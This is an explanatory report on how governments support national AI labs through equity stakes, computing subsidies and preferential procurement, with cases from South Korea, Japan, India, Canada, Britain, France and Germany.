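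A small stake can work this way if the promises carry penalties. In 2025 Bpifrance bought just under 2 percent of Opella, which makes France's most popular painkiller, when Sanofi sold half of the company to an American investment firm. The French government negotiated fines of up to €40 million if Opella stopped production at its French sites and €100,000 for each job it cut there. An owner can calculate those costs before deciding whether to leave. But the fines came from a contract, and France could have demanded them as a condition of approving the sale, without buying any shares.

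Canada's own experience is less encouraging. Element AI, a Montreal company that aimed to become a national champion, raised about US$150 million in 2019. Quebec's public pension manager led the round, the Quebec government took part, and a federal development bank was already a shareholder. These three public shareholders could not keep the company Canadian once it ran short of customers and money. A year after the round, the American software company ServiceNow bought it for a reported US$230 million, less than it had raised in total. ServiceNow kept a research group in Montreal, so many of the jobs stayed. Ottawa has given Cohere far more support than those public investors gave Element AI, and a better-funded lab has less reason to sell.

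**Dilution** is a slower problem. Whenever a lab sells new shares, a shareholder who buys none of them ends up with a smaller part of the company. If new shares make up a fraction *x* of the company after each round, a stake *s* shrinks after *k* rounds to

$$s\,(1-x)^k$$

The new shares issued in Mistral's last funding round made up about a seventh of the company, if its €21 billion valuation includes the money raised. If Cohere issued the same proportion of new shares in each of three rounds, Canada's stake would fall from 4.4 percent to about 2.8 percent. Three more rounds are quite likely because training costs are rising quickly, and a government that wanted to keep its percentage would have to buy shares in each one.

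A special share can preserve a state's rights in a company even when its ordinary shareholding shrinks, as Britain's investment in the satellite operator OneWeb shows. Britain paid $500 million in 2020 to help rescue OneWeb from bankruptcy. New investors then diluted its holding, and after OneWeb merged with the French operator Eutelsat in 2023, Britain held only about 11 percent of the combined group. But it kept a special share in OneWeb, with rights over national security and the location of the headquarters.

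Investment agreements in start-ups often contain a drag-along clause, under which a majority that accepts an offer can force all other shareholders, including a state, to sell on the same terms. If Britain had owned 5 percent of DeepMind under such a clause when Google bought the company in 2014, it would have received about $25 million but could not have blocked the sale without a consent right.

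A government may not want to block a sale. Carney described Canada's investment as commercial, and a commercial investor should welcome a high price. If an American company offered twice what Canada had paid, the treasury would make a profit of up to C$1.6 billion by accepting. The finance minister and the AI minister might well disagree about whether to accept, and a later government might care more about the profit than about digital sovereignty.

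**Foreign co-investors** have their own interests, and two of them could have more influence over Cohere's plans than their votes suggest. Schwarz Group, the German retailer behind the Lidl supermarkets, owned more than a fifth of Aleph Alpha and is leading a $600 million investment in Cohere, according to The Decoder. Its cloud service will also host Cohere's systems, so some of the lab's weights will run on Schwarz's machines, while Canada has announced no comparable access. Nvidia, which makes the kind of chips that labs need for training, has also invested in Cohere.

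Cohere also has to satisfy two governments. If it had to close a research centre, Canada would want it to protect Toronto and Germany would want it to protect Heidelberg, where Aleph Alpha has its main office. Canada could withhold a payment, and Germany could perhaps use its special rights. Neither government could order Cohere to train a particular model, but together they might stop it from leaving either country, and they would make it harder for the company to adapt when money was short.

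A foreign company may be able to get a lab's staff and the use of its models without buying the lab. In 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a Californian lab, and paid about $650 million, largely for a licence to use its models. Inflection's shareholders kept their shares, but the company had lost most of the people who made it valuable. A similar deal with Cohere would leave the company incorporated and headquartered in Canada, and a German veto that covered only takeovers would not block the deal. A consent right over licences could keep the model weights from the foreign company, but it would not prevent researchers from resigning to work there.

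## Subsidised computing power

Canada was helping Cohere long before it agreed to buy shares in the company. In December 2024 the government committed up to C$240 million to help Cohere pay for computing power in a new Canadian data centre, and it received no voting rights in return.

A state subsidises computing power when it pays for, lends or discounts the processors that a lab trains on, but doesn't own the lab. The processors may be in a public supercomputer or a commercial data centre. When a publicly owned lab uses a public machine, as the Swiss universities did for Apertus, the tie is state ownership. A ministry that rents chips to run its own services is only a customer. If a state takes shares in exchange for chips, it has two ties to the lab.

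### From application to obligation

Most of these subsidies follow the same steps. The state first decides who may apply. Britain invites start-ups, while South Korea wanted groups of companies that could build a large model from scratch. Applicants explain what they would train and how much computing they need, usually in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one hour of work by one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI training. A panel picks the winners, and the state allocates the computing, sometimes in instalments that depend on milestones such as a finished training run. Evaluators then test the model. In return, the lab may have to submit a report, release the model's weights or offer the state a chance to invest, or it may have no obligations.

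A state has more leverage over a lab if it runs the computers itself than if it refunds part of the lab's bill. A state that runs the computers can halt a training run that is already under way. If it gives refunds instead, the lab holds the contract with the cloud company, so the state can only stop paying.

### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea's science ministry launched its national AI foundation model project in June 2025. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other people adapt. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to eliminate teams in rounds until two were left.

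Teams can earn 100 points in each round. In the first, which ended in January 2026, benchmarks (standard tests) counted for 40 points, assessments by ten outside experts for 35, and assessments by 49 professional users for 25. LG AI Research came first and got full marks from the users. NC AI had a low benchmark score and was eliminated. Naver Cloud scored well enough to continue, but Digital Today reported that the ministry eliminated it because its model wasn't independent enough. The ministry had meant to drop only one team, so it held another call for applications and added a group led by a start-up, Motif Technologies.

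The second round, in August, caused a bigger argument. Motif came last and was eliminated, even though its model outscored the other three on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of benchmarks. Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the ministry itself ranked Motif's model tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China.

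The scoring formula shows how this could happen. The index supplied 25 of the 40 benchmark points. If the ministry simply took a quarter of each index score, Motif's lead over LG was worth

$$25 \times \frac{47-31}{100} = 4 \text{ points}$$

which matches Motif's complaint that the formula had shrunk a 16-point gap to about four. The best and worst teams differed by 2.4 points in the expert assessment and by 5 in the user assessment, and those two gaps together could easily outweigh Motif's lead. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said that Motif had done somewhat worse on usability. Motif asked for the detailed scores and the experts' reasons, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The ministry dismissed its objection in September.

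The three remaining teams are now in the third round. Each gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half. A ministry official valued each team's allocation at about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million), based on the cost of a six-month lease, according to 안 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. The round runs until the end of January 2027, and the ministry expects to name the two finalists in mid-February, according to 이 (2026) in *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*.

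### Japan, India, Canada and Britain

Japan spreads its support across many more developers. Its economy ministry started GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, in February 2024. GENIAC ties computing subsidies for model developers to delivery milestones, as Nandlall describes in *Sovereign AI strategies are converging on bottleneck blueprints*. The first cycle supported ten projects, and later cycles supported 20 and 24. One early participant, the start-up Stockmark, trained a 100-billion-parameter model and published its weights.

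The IndiaAI Mission subsidises the price that approved private cloud companies charge for the use of chips. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam AI, a private company in Bengaluru, to build an Indian language model from scratch, and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. CNAS noted that Sarvam was one of the labs India showcased at its AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. Sarvam later published the weights of two models. The mission's call for proposals allowed the government to treat part of the support as a grant and take equity for the rest. It is unclear how much of Sarvam, if any, the state has acquired this way.

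Canada's grant to Cohere was part of a C$2 billion computing strategy, which also includes a fund to help smaller companies pay for computing. Cohere was to use the grant to buy capacity from CoreWeave, an American cloud company that was opening a data centre in Canada. The government could therefore determine where the processors were located without owning them.

Britain gives away time on its public supercomputers. In April 2026 its Sovereign AI fund named its first six recipients, the start-ups Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. The fund judged applicants on strategic relevance, technical quality, potential to grow and need for computing power, and offers each recipient up to a million GPU hours, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Not all six train large models; Doubleword,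 for example, sells software for running existing ones.

A million GPU hours is a useful amount, but not enough for a large language model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 1.4 million hours for Olmo 3.1, an American open model with 32 billion parameters, and about 6 million for the larger version of Apertus. The other grants can be put in the same unit by multiplying the number of chips by the hours in half a year, about 4,380:

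$$1{,}000 \times 4{,}380 \approx 4.4 \text{ million (each Korean team)}$$

$$4{,}096 \times 4{,}380 \approx 17.9 \text{ million (Sarvam)}$$

These totals assume that every chip runs all the time, which never happens. They also understate the Korean grant, because a B200 does much more work per hour than an H100. Even so, Britain is giving each start-up enough computing power for experiments or a specialised model, while India and South Korea are paying for attempts at a national model.

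| Programme | Amount | How the state selects | Release of weights | What the state can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About 1,000 B200 chips per team for six months | Rounds of tests that eliminate teams | The ministry expects teams to publish | Nothing now; shares in a planned successor programme |
| Japan (GENIAC) | Part of each project's computing costs | Competitive calls, in cycles | Some developers publish | Progress against milestones |
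| India (Sarvam) | 4,096 H100 chips for six months | Choice among proposals | Sarvam has published two models | Possibly equity |
| Canada (Cohere) | Up to C$240 million | Support for a named company | No duty announced | Use of a data centre in Canada |
| Britain | Up to 1 million GPU hours per start-up | Open call with four criteria | No duty announced | First refusal on later investment, for some recipients |

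A right of first refusal, such as Britain's, usually means that a start-up that has agreed terms with a new investor must first offer the same terms to the holder of the right. The fund can then wait until a private investor has set a price, and invest only in the companies that turn out well. This gives the public a chance to profit from the computing it gave away. But it may also make it harder for the start-up to attract investors, who have less reason to spend weeks studying a company if the government can take their place in the deal.

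A right of first refusal lets the fund stop a foreign takeover only if it covers a sale of the whole company and the fund can match the price. Matching Google's offer for DeepMind, for example, would have used up most of the £500 million fund. The right also gives Britain no say over a company's model weights or research. At most, a founder who hopes the fund will invest has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

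### Public machines in the European Union

The European Union goes further than Britain in sharing machines, because it owns supercomputers with its member states through a joint body, EuroHPC. EuroHPC gives start-ups and researchers time on machines such as Leonardo in Italy and LUMI in Finland. Mistral thanked Leonardo's operators for their help when it published its first model in 2023. Neither Italy nor the EU got a share of Mistral or a say over its later models in return.

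The EU has sometimes asked for more. In 2024 four companies won a total of 8 million hours on European supercomputers in a competition called the Large AI Grand Challenge. Within a year they had to publish either their models, under a licence that allowed at least non-commercial use, or their research findings. One winner, the Latvian company Tilde, trained a model for European languages and published its weights. But a company could keep its weights private by publishing its research findings instead.

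The planned "AI gigafactories" would be much larger, with about 100,000 advanced processors each. The EU intends to put €20 billion of public money towards four or five of them. A January 2026 amendment to the EuroHPC rules requires that European-led groups run the sites and entitles the EU to a share of the computing time, which it can pass on to start-ups. If the EU's share of one site were a tenth, it would control the equivalent of 10,000 processors, as many as South Korea plans to buy for its next national programme.

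The public would then own part of the machine but no share of the labs that use it. Owning the machine gives the EU more lasting leverage than a grant, because it can reallocate computing time each year. The EU has much less leverage over a company like Mistral, which can also get computing power from private investors. Nandlall criticises governments that subsidise access to chips and models they don't control, and notes that industrial electricity costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States. A lab that can pay for its own computing power might therefore prefer to train elsewhere.

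### How one criterion steers research

Naver Cloud's elimination shows how a test can determine what a lab works on. The Korean ministry wanted "independent" models, which it defined as domestic models whose makers had done everything from the design to the main training, rather than adapting a foreign model. As a minimum condition, a team had to set the weights to fresh starting values and train them itself, though it could use open-source designs and code.

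The experts checked this by reading each team's technical report and training logs. A log can be revealing because an untrained model can only guess. Training software measures error as a "loss", the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token (a word or part of a word). Upstage's models choose among 196,608 tokens, so a model that guesses evenly among them has a loss of

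$$-\ln\frac{1}{196{,}608} \approx 12.2$$

A well-trained model of this kind has a loss of around 2. If the loss in a team's log starts near 2, the team probably began with already-trained weights.

Naver Cloud's case needed no such investigation, because the company disclosed in its technical report that its video and audio encoders used the weights of an existing open model. These encoders convert images and sound into a form the rest of the model can process. Ryu told reporters that using an outside encoder was common, but that Naver had not trained the borrowed weights any further, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails*. After the evaluation was over, Naver explained that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed part was small.

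Any remaining team that wants its model to handle images must now use staff and chips to train its own encoder, even if a free one would work just as well. The ministry did not have to order anyone to do this work. It also promised to make the rule more precise by scoring teams on how much of the training they do themselves, which would give them a reason to replace other borrowed parts too.

Upstage could reuse weights under the independence rule because they were its own. It started its second model with about 2.3 percent of the parameters taken from its first. In a test on a slightly smaller model, this cut the text needed to reach a given loss from 21.5 billion tokens to 12.6 billion, according to Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Upstage trained the full model on about 12 trillion tokens, so a saving of 9 billion would be less than a tenth of a percent unless the advantage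 kept growing. The rule favours labs that build on their own earlier models, but Upstage's figures don't show that this saves much computing.

The rule does little to protect South Korea from being cut off from foreign models, since nobody can switch off an encoder that Naver has already downloaded. The better argument for the rule is that it builds skill. Ryu said that teams should train models themselves rather than free-ride on other people's experience, and a country that has only ever adapted foreign models may be unable to replace them if foreign labs stop publishing. Researchers should decide whether encoders are the best place to build that skill, but in this project the ministry has largely decided for them.

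A duty to publish can also steer research, though less strongly. The Korean ministry expects the teams to release their results as open source, and Naver Cloud published its project models in December 2025, before it was eliminated. A company that must publish a model has a reason to keep its most valuable data and methods for a different one, so the state might pay for the model that the lab cares about less.

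### Weights on someone else's machine

During training, a lab regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a broken chip doesn't cost it weeks of work. These copies are on the storage of the machine it is using, and the machine's administrators can usually get at them. The files are large but easy to carry. At two bytes per weight, the 250 billion weights of Upstage's second model take up

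$$250 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 500 \text{ gigabytes}$$

which fits on a portable drive. A lab can encrypt its checkpoints, but it normally has to decrypt the weights to train them. Some newer chips can hide the weights from the operator even then, if the operator has set them up to do so.

Even when the state pays for the computers, the people with access to them often don't work for the state. The Korean government leases chips from cloud companies, including SK Telecom, which is also a contestant. A team's unfinished model could therefore be stored in a rival's data centre, though Lablup, a partner in Upstage's consortium, ran Upstage's GPU clusters. In Britain, the University of Bristol operates Isambard-AI, the country's largest public AI supercomputer.

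None of the five governments has announced that it may keep or use the weights of the models it subsidises, so the companies control the weights until they publish them. If an administrator in Seoul copied a checkpoint, the copy would be worth very little once Upstage released the finished model a month later. The risk of copying lasts longer for Cosine, which has good reason to keep its weights private because it builds coding models for defence and other sensitive customers. Cosine says that the British grant lets it train on "sovereign infrastructure" for the first time, and it presumably trusts a British university more than a foreign cloud company.

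Canada's grant shows that a machine's location doesn't determine who can access its files. Chatham House explains that the CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to provide data they store abroad. CoreWeave is one such company, so if Cohere keeps checkpoints in CoreWeave's Canadian data centre, American authorities might be able to obtain them, even though Canada paid for some of the computing.

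### Whether labs train to the state's tests

Governments can fairly argue that a computing subsidy leaves a lab independent. The state gets no votes and cannot replace the lab's head, and the lab chooses its own design. A lab that dislikes the terms can decline the next grant, while a company with a state owner has no such choice. The Korean ministry also says it agreed the second-round test criteria with the companies in advance, and it is discussing the third-round criteria with the three that remain.

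South Korean labs nonetheless seem to adjust their work to the tests. 유 (2026) reported in *독파모 2차 평가 초읽기···정예팀 4곳의 막판 '필승 전략'* that, before the second round, the teams expected practical use to count for more and concentrated on finding real customers and uses as well as on raising performance. The scoring gave them good reason to, since each point on the international index was worth only about a quarter of a point in the evaluation. The 5 points between the best and worst user scores were therefore worth as much as 20 points on the index. Building a better demonstration website is probably much easier than raising a model's index score by 20 points.

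Even a team with its own chips had to work to the schedule of the project, which was a government competition. SK Telecom bought the processors for A.X K1, its first-round model, but developed the model in about four months as part of the project. The company's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) attributes several design decisions to that timetable and to a fixed computing budget.

Teams might also raise their scores without making their models more useful, which would be more troubling. *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"* (서, 2026) cites people in the industry who said that AfterQuery, an American data company, had approached the teams around July and suggested that its data and methods could raise their scores on particular benchmarks. Nobody has shown that any team bought AfterQuery's data. At the ministry's request, Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, investigated and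 found no sign of systematic memorisation or of training too closely to the test. This is somewhat reassuring, but Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, and it is hard to work out from those what data the model learned from.

Lee Seung-hyun, who teaches at Gachon University, objects to the test itself. In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (2026), 서 reports that Lee would give foreign indexes at most 20 to 30 percent of the score, because a heavier weight would direct the national budget towards a foreign leaderboard. The second round was already within his limit, with 25 points out of 100 for the index. Motif had the best index score and still lost, so a lab that ignored the ministry's other criteria to raise its index score would have made a serious mistake.

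It is harder to tell how much of this the subsidy caused. Labs everywhere compete on the same indexes, and Upstage would probably have worked on agents (models that carry out long tasks) without a government contest, since its customers want them. The independence rule is the clearest case of steering, because a company with no interest in passing the test would have little reason to retrain a part that already works. The subsidy also probably steers a start-up more than it steers LG or SK Telecom, which can pay for chips themselves. Overall, these labs' research receives conditional support.

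### When the money ends

A lab that leaves a programme keeps its model weights and staff but loses its subsidised chips. Replacing the Korean allocation would cost a company about 80 billion won a year (nearly $60 million) at the ministry's valuation. LG or SK Telecom could afford that, but it would be a heavy expense for Upstage or Motif. The state therefore has influence over research only as long as the lab needs another allocation, which could be a long time for a start-up.

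Elimination hasn't always ended public support. The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026) reported that Naver Cloud won a separate government project in September 2026 to develop a model for cybersecurity. The project was useful for Naver, but it moved part of the company's research to a subject the government had chosen. Ryu has acknowledged that the contest left eliminated companies with a stigma. An Gwang-seop, who teaches at Sejong University, argues that what happens to eliminated teams over the next six months will show whether the government really wants to develop the whole industry.

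The finalists face a different uncertainty, because the government now considers the existing project too small. The ministry reached that conclusion after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model well ahead of anything the Korean teams had built, in April 2026 and after it had consulted companies and experts. It now plans a separate "frontier AI" programme with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of public money. Most of that would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and companies would have to match the public money with private investment, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026).

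The ministry still promises each finalist 1,000 chips throughout 2027. But the new programme will be open to other companies, and officials haven't decided what advantage, if any, the finalists will have in it. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts the older project will keep its purpose. He expects companies and public institutions to use the new programme's model if it is better. A team that spent 18 months preparing for the ministry's tests could then win and find few customers for its model.

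The new money would come as equity, possibly through a company set up for the purpose, so that the public can share in any profits. Canada has already moved from paying for Cohere's computing to buying its shares, and Britain has kept the option of buying shares in some of its start-ups. Governments seem to want more in return as the sums grow, which is reasonable, since 10,000 of the newest chips are harder to write off than a million GPU hours. In 2027 the Korean finalists will choose between joining a programme in which the state is an investor and taking the promised 1,000 chips to adapt their existing models for particular industries. A company that wants to train a much larger model without the state as an investor will have to find its own chips.

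## Preference in government purchasing

A lab that sells enough to ministries can pay for its own chips, so some governments buy from a favoured lab partly to keep it in business. They also do it so that no foreign company can cut off their access to AI.

In this form of tie, the state favours a lab when buying AI. A purchase shows preference if the state shuts out a better or cheaper foreign offer. A ministry that compares Mistral with OpenAI and finds Mistral better value is making an ordinary purchase. Foreign labs seldom bid when they expect to lose, so one usually has to check whether a foreign lab could have bid at all.

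A state can favour a lab in several ways:

- It can reserve a contract for suppliers from certain countries, or award it to one lab without competition.
- It can sign a framework agreement, which fixes the terms in advance so that many public bodies can order without a new tender. Such an agreement rarely obliges anyone to order anything.
- It can require a security certificate that only some suppliers can get.
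- It can promise to be an anchor customer, meaning a first large buyer whose orders reassure investors and other customers.

France's certificate for cloud services, SecNumCloud, caps non-European ownership of a cloud company at 24 percent per shareholder and 39 percent in total. Numspot, a company founded by French public and private groups, plans to offer public bodies Mistral's models on a SecNumCloud platform, according to LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026). But the certificate covers the cloud and not the model, so a certified cloud could also run open weights from Meta or Alibaba. The certificate also holds back some European suppliers. LeMagIT's *SAP décline une « souveraineté à la carte »* (2026) reported that the German software company SAP will not have its full range in certified hosting until 2029.

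A ministry can also favour a lab without excluding anyone, by awarding points for sovereignty. Suppose a foreign lab scores 90 for performance and 20 for sovereignty, and a domestic lab scores 75 and 90. If sovereignty has weight *w*, the domestic lab wins when

$$75(1-w) + 90w > 90(1-w) + 20w \iff w > \tfrac{15}{85} \approx 0.18$$

The ministry could truthfully say that it had considered every offer, even though its choice of weight had decided the result.

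### Mistral and the French armed forces

The French armed forces ministry already had a generative AI platform, GenIAl.intradef, which it opened to all its staff in early 2025 (Ministère des Armées, 2025). That March, its AI agency, AMIAD, signed a memorandum with Mistral on closer ties, the ministry announced. A framework agreement followed on 16 December 2025. It runs for three years and covers the armed services and bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. Mistral said that its products would run on France's own infrastructure and that it would fine-tune models for the ministry, Marchandon reported for Reuters.

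The evidence that this was a preference is good but circumstantial, since no rejected foreign offer is publicly known. AMIAD had picked Mistral as a partner nine months before the contract. Airbus (2025), announcing a contract of its own, said the agency's purpose includes avoiding dependence on other nations, an aim that an American lab would have struggled to meet at any price.

The ministry has not disclosed the agreement's value. Airbus's contract, for building AI into weapons and information systems, is worth up to €50 million. If Mistral's three-year agreement were worth that maximum, it would bring in about €17 million a year. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in February 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $400 million, or roughly €340 million. The armed forces would then account for about 5 percent of Mistral's revenue, enough that losing the agreement would hurt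 the company, though it could survive.

Other French public bodies also buy from Mistral. The Caisse des Dépôts, which holds a small indirect stake in Mistral as co-owner of Bpifrance, signed a framework agreement for itself and its subsidiaries. The agreement starts with 40,000 licences and can grow to 100,000 (Torregano, 2026, *CDC Partners with Mistral AI*). At an assumed €20 per user per month, it would be worth between €9.6 million and €24 million a year, possibly more than the defence agreement. The Ministère de l’économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) capped the ministry's share of a joint trial of the Mistral Medium model at €129,849.19.

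French universities are also testing Mistral Medium and its chat app during 2026, and the organisers have linked the trial to a future framework agreement (Amue's *MISTRAL ESR* (2026)). Any lab might be able to bid for that agreement, but Mistral will have an advantage because staff will know its tools and universities may write their requirements with those tools in mind.

### The Franco-German plan with Mistral and SAP

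In November 2025 the French and German governments announced a partnership with Mistral and SAP to bring AI into public administration. BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), a joint press release published by Germany's digital ministry, lists four areas of work:

- a "sovereign" version of the software that runs an organisation's finances, staffing and purchasing, with AI built in
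- automation of financial tasks such as sorting invoices and checking accounts
- AI agents that help civil servants draft documents and help citizens check what they are entitled to
- joint innovation labs and training for staff

The governments built a preference into the plan by naming two suppliers before agreeing on a contract and inviting others to join only if they were European. David Amiel, a French minister, called the plan an opportunity to promote sovereign products through public procurement.

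Ministers from both countries were to chair a board that would "steer the cooperation", coordinate the two companies' contributions, and keep the work in line with national and European aims. These powers concern a joint project, and the governments did not announce any right for the board to decide who receives Mistral's weights, which models Mistral trains outside the project, or who runs the company. A binding framework agreement, due by mid-2026, was to settle the governance, scope and financing, with the first uses to follow between 2026 and 2030.

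The four parties did not sign a binding agreement. The German government confirmed in December 2026 that it had signed only a letter of intent to explore closer cooperation, according to the Bundestag's *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP* (2026). No such agreement therefore gives the board authority over either company.

Whether Germany withdrew depends partly on wording. *德国退出示范项目，因为欧洲“AI独苗”靠不住？* (Global Times, 2026) relayed a report in *Die Welt* that the government had no plans to buy from Mistral and that the companies would develop the project on their own. The digital ministry then denied that Germany had withdrawn and said the cooperation was continuing unchanged (heise online, *Digitalministerium stellt klar*, 2026). Both accounts can be true because Germany had never promised to buy anything.

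The government gave no reason for the missing agreement. Journalists suggested two possible reasons, competition from the merged Cohere and Aleph Alpha and doubts about Mistral's quality. The head of Ecosia, a Berlin search engine, said he was leaving Mistral because its available models were a year behind the competition. Mistral's Large 4, released in October, did well on some tasks but remained behind the best American and Chinese models overall. If quality was the reason, Germany was unwilling to accept weaker models in order to favor a European lab.

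### Germany and Canada as customers of Cohere

Germany's second candidate is Cohere, in which it plans to take its one-euro stake. When Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their merger in April 2026, the German government was "set to become an anchor customer", according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*. The announcement did not include a contract value or duration. The German military already used Aleph Alpha's technology, so some of the government's business predates the merger.

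In August 2025, Canada signed a memorandum with Cohere on finding uses for the company's AI in the public service. *Cohere’s Aleph Alpha deal sets the stage* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 Cohere had won its first significant federal contract, with the Innovation Department, and was trying to sell to the armed forces. The price of that contract isn't publicly known.

| Buyer and lab | Commitment | Published size and duration |
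|---|---|---|
| French armed forces ministry and Mistral | Framework agreement | Three years; no value |
| Caisse des Dépôts and Mistral | Framework agreement | 40,000 licences, up to 100,000 |
| France and Germany with Mistral and SAP | Letter of intent | No binding contract |
| Germany and Cohere | Expected role as anchor customer | None |
| Canada and Cohere | Memorandum, then a departmental contract | None |

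Cohere had annual recurring revenue of about $240 million in September 2025, so a large government could soon matter to it. In the preamble to a parliamentary question, members of the Bundestag put federal spending on Microsoft licences at €481.4 million in 2025. Most of that presumably buys office software, which Cohere doesn't make. But if Germany spent a tenth as much on Cohere, about $56 million at recent exchange rates, it would provide

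$$\frac{56}{240+56} \approx 19\%$$

of the company's revenue on those figures. That would be a much stronger position than France seems to have with Mistral. So far Germany has an expected role and no published order.

### What the contract gives the state

A public buyer usually wants a copy of the model on machines it controls. This is the most valuable right it can get, because it gives the same protection from a cut-off as open weights. The French armed forces have this arrangement. The European Space Agency is considering something similar, and agreed in a September 2026 letter of intent with Mistral to examine running AI on European infrastructure, with safeguards for traceability and auditability (ESA, 2026). An audit right lets a buyer inspect records of how the system works and who used it.

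Continuity is harder to secure, because a licence may expire with the contract and leave a ministry with model files it is no longer allowed to use. The ministry can negotiate a permanent licence, or have an independent agent hold a copy of the weights and release it if the lab goes bankrupt. Neither is necessary for models that Mistral publishes under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

When a state buys a copy of a model, the lab still owns the model and can normally sell the same weights to another government, license them abroad or publish them. Fine-tuning complicates this because it produces new weights that combine the lab's work with the ministry's data. A careful contract gives the ministry exclusive use of the adapted version and bars the lab from reusing the data. The lab would still own the base model and could stop developing the product line the ministry relies on.

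Government purchasing leaves Mistral in control of the weights of its unpublished models. If a foreign buyer took over the lab, the armed forces would still have any copy of a model they held, but their contract gives them no known right to prevent the takeover.

### The law on favouring suppliers

EU law forbids much of the preference for national labs that governments say they want to give. For contracts above a threshold, currently about €140,000 for services bought by central government, ministries must normally advertise across the EU and treat all EU companies equally. France therefore can't reserve an ordinary office contract for French labs and exclude German labs.

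Trade agreements extend similar rights to some outsiders. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement binds the EU, Canada, the United States, Japan and South Korea, among others, for the purchases they have listed. The EU's list includes computer services. Canada also has a trade agreement with the EU that covers procurement. Cohere and Google can therefore both bid for many German contracts by right. China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not joined the WTO agreement, so it doesn't stop them from favouring their own labs or entitle a Chinese lab to equal treatment in Germany.

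Defence is the main exception. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state protect its essential security interests in the trade in arms and military material. France has formally designated defence AI as such an interest, according to a notice republished by AASSDN, an association of former members of the French secret services. The designation would help France defend awarding Mistral a contract without competition, but might not be enough. In 2008 the EU Court of Justice ruled against Italy for buying helicopters from the Italian firm Agusta without a tender, partly because the fire service and other civilian bodies also used them. A model that analyses captured documents fits the exception well, but an assistant that summarises meetings seems harder to justify because civilian bodies could use it too.

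The ordinary procurement directive also exempts research services unless the public buyer alone receives the benefits and pays the whole cost. A ministry that shares the results with a lab can therefore choose its partner more freely, so it is easiest to favour a lab in deals that give the state less exclusive control.

Companies can challenge a government tender, as happened with Germany's federal AI cloud. The tender notice, *BMDS-KI-Plattform*, included a call for competition and provided for two suppliers and a maximum value of €249.6 million. Google and a German IT company, adesso, filed complaints but later withdrew them, according to T-Systems' *Sovereign AI platform for the German federal government* (2026). T-Systems, which belongs to Deutsche Telekom, and SAP ranked first. *Germany Stack* (Chizhik, 2026) noted that neither winning consortium contained a large American cloud company.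 That alone is weak evidence of preference, since Google could take part and a German company also complained. Because both companies withdrew, their complaints did not test how far a ministry may go in demanding "sovereign" technology.

The second consortium includes Schwarz Digits, part of the retail group that is investing in Cohere and will host its systems. Cohere could therefore reach German ministries through this cloud without winning a large contract of its own.

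The European Commission wants to loosen these limits. In January 2025 it promised to propose a European preference in public procurement for strategic sectors, and its October 2025 strategy for applying AI encouraged public bodies to "buy European", particularly open-source AI. France and Germany have also agreed common criteria for judging digital sovereignty, which they want the EU to adopt. But enthusiasm may be fading. According to the Global Times, Politico reported that European officials were shifting their attention in October 2026 from who owns an AI model to whether Europeans can put it to use. A European preference would also have to comply with the WTO agreement, unless the EU renegotiated its commitments or relied on security exceptions.

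### Whether a large buyer sets the research agenda

The argument that a dominant buyer steers research is easy to state. A lab has a limited number of researchers and will assign them to whatever brings in the most money. Suppose it can either improve its general model, which raises revenue from all customers by a fraction *g*, or build something only the state wants, which raises the state's spending by a fraction *h*. If the state provides a share *s* of revenue, the lab gains more from the state's project when

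$$s\,h > g \iff s > \frac{g}{h}$$

If the general gain is 5 percent and the gain on the state's contract is 50 percent, the threshold is 10 percent of revenue. France's armed forces would lose out to the other customers because they provide only 5 percent of revenue, as estimated above. Germany would get its project if it provided 19 percent of Cohere's revenue. The gains are invented, but they illustrate why a buyer's share of revenue matters more than the prestige of its contract. A letter of intent gives the state very little influence because it brings in no revenue.

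In 1962 the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made, mainly for missiles and spacecraft, and the makers worked hard on the reliability it demanded. By 1968 its share had fallen to a little over a third. In 1980 the Pentagon had to start a separate research programme because companies serving the commercial market were no longer developing the military chips it wanted.

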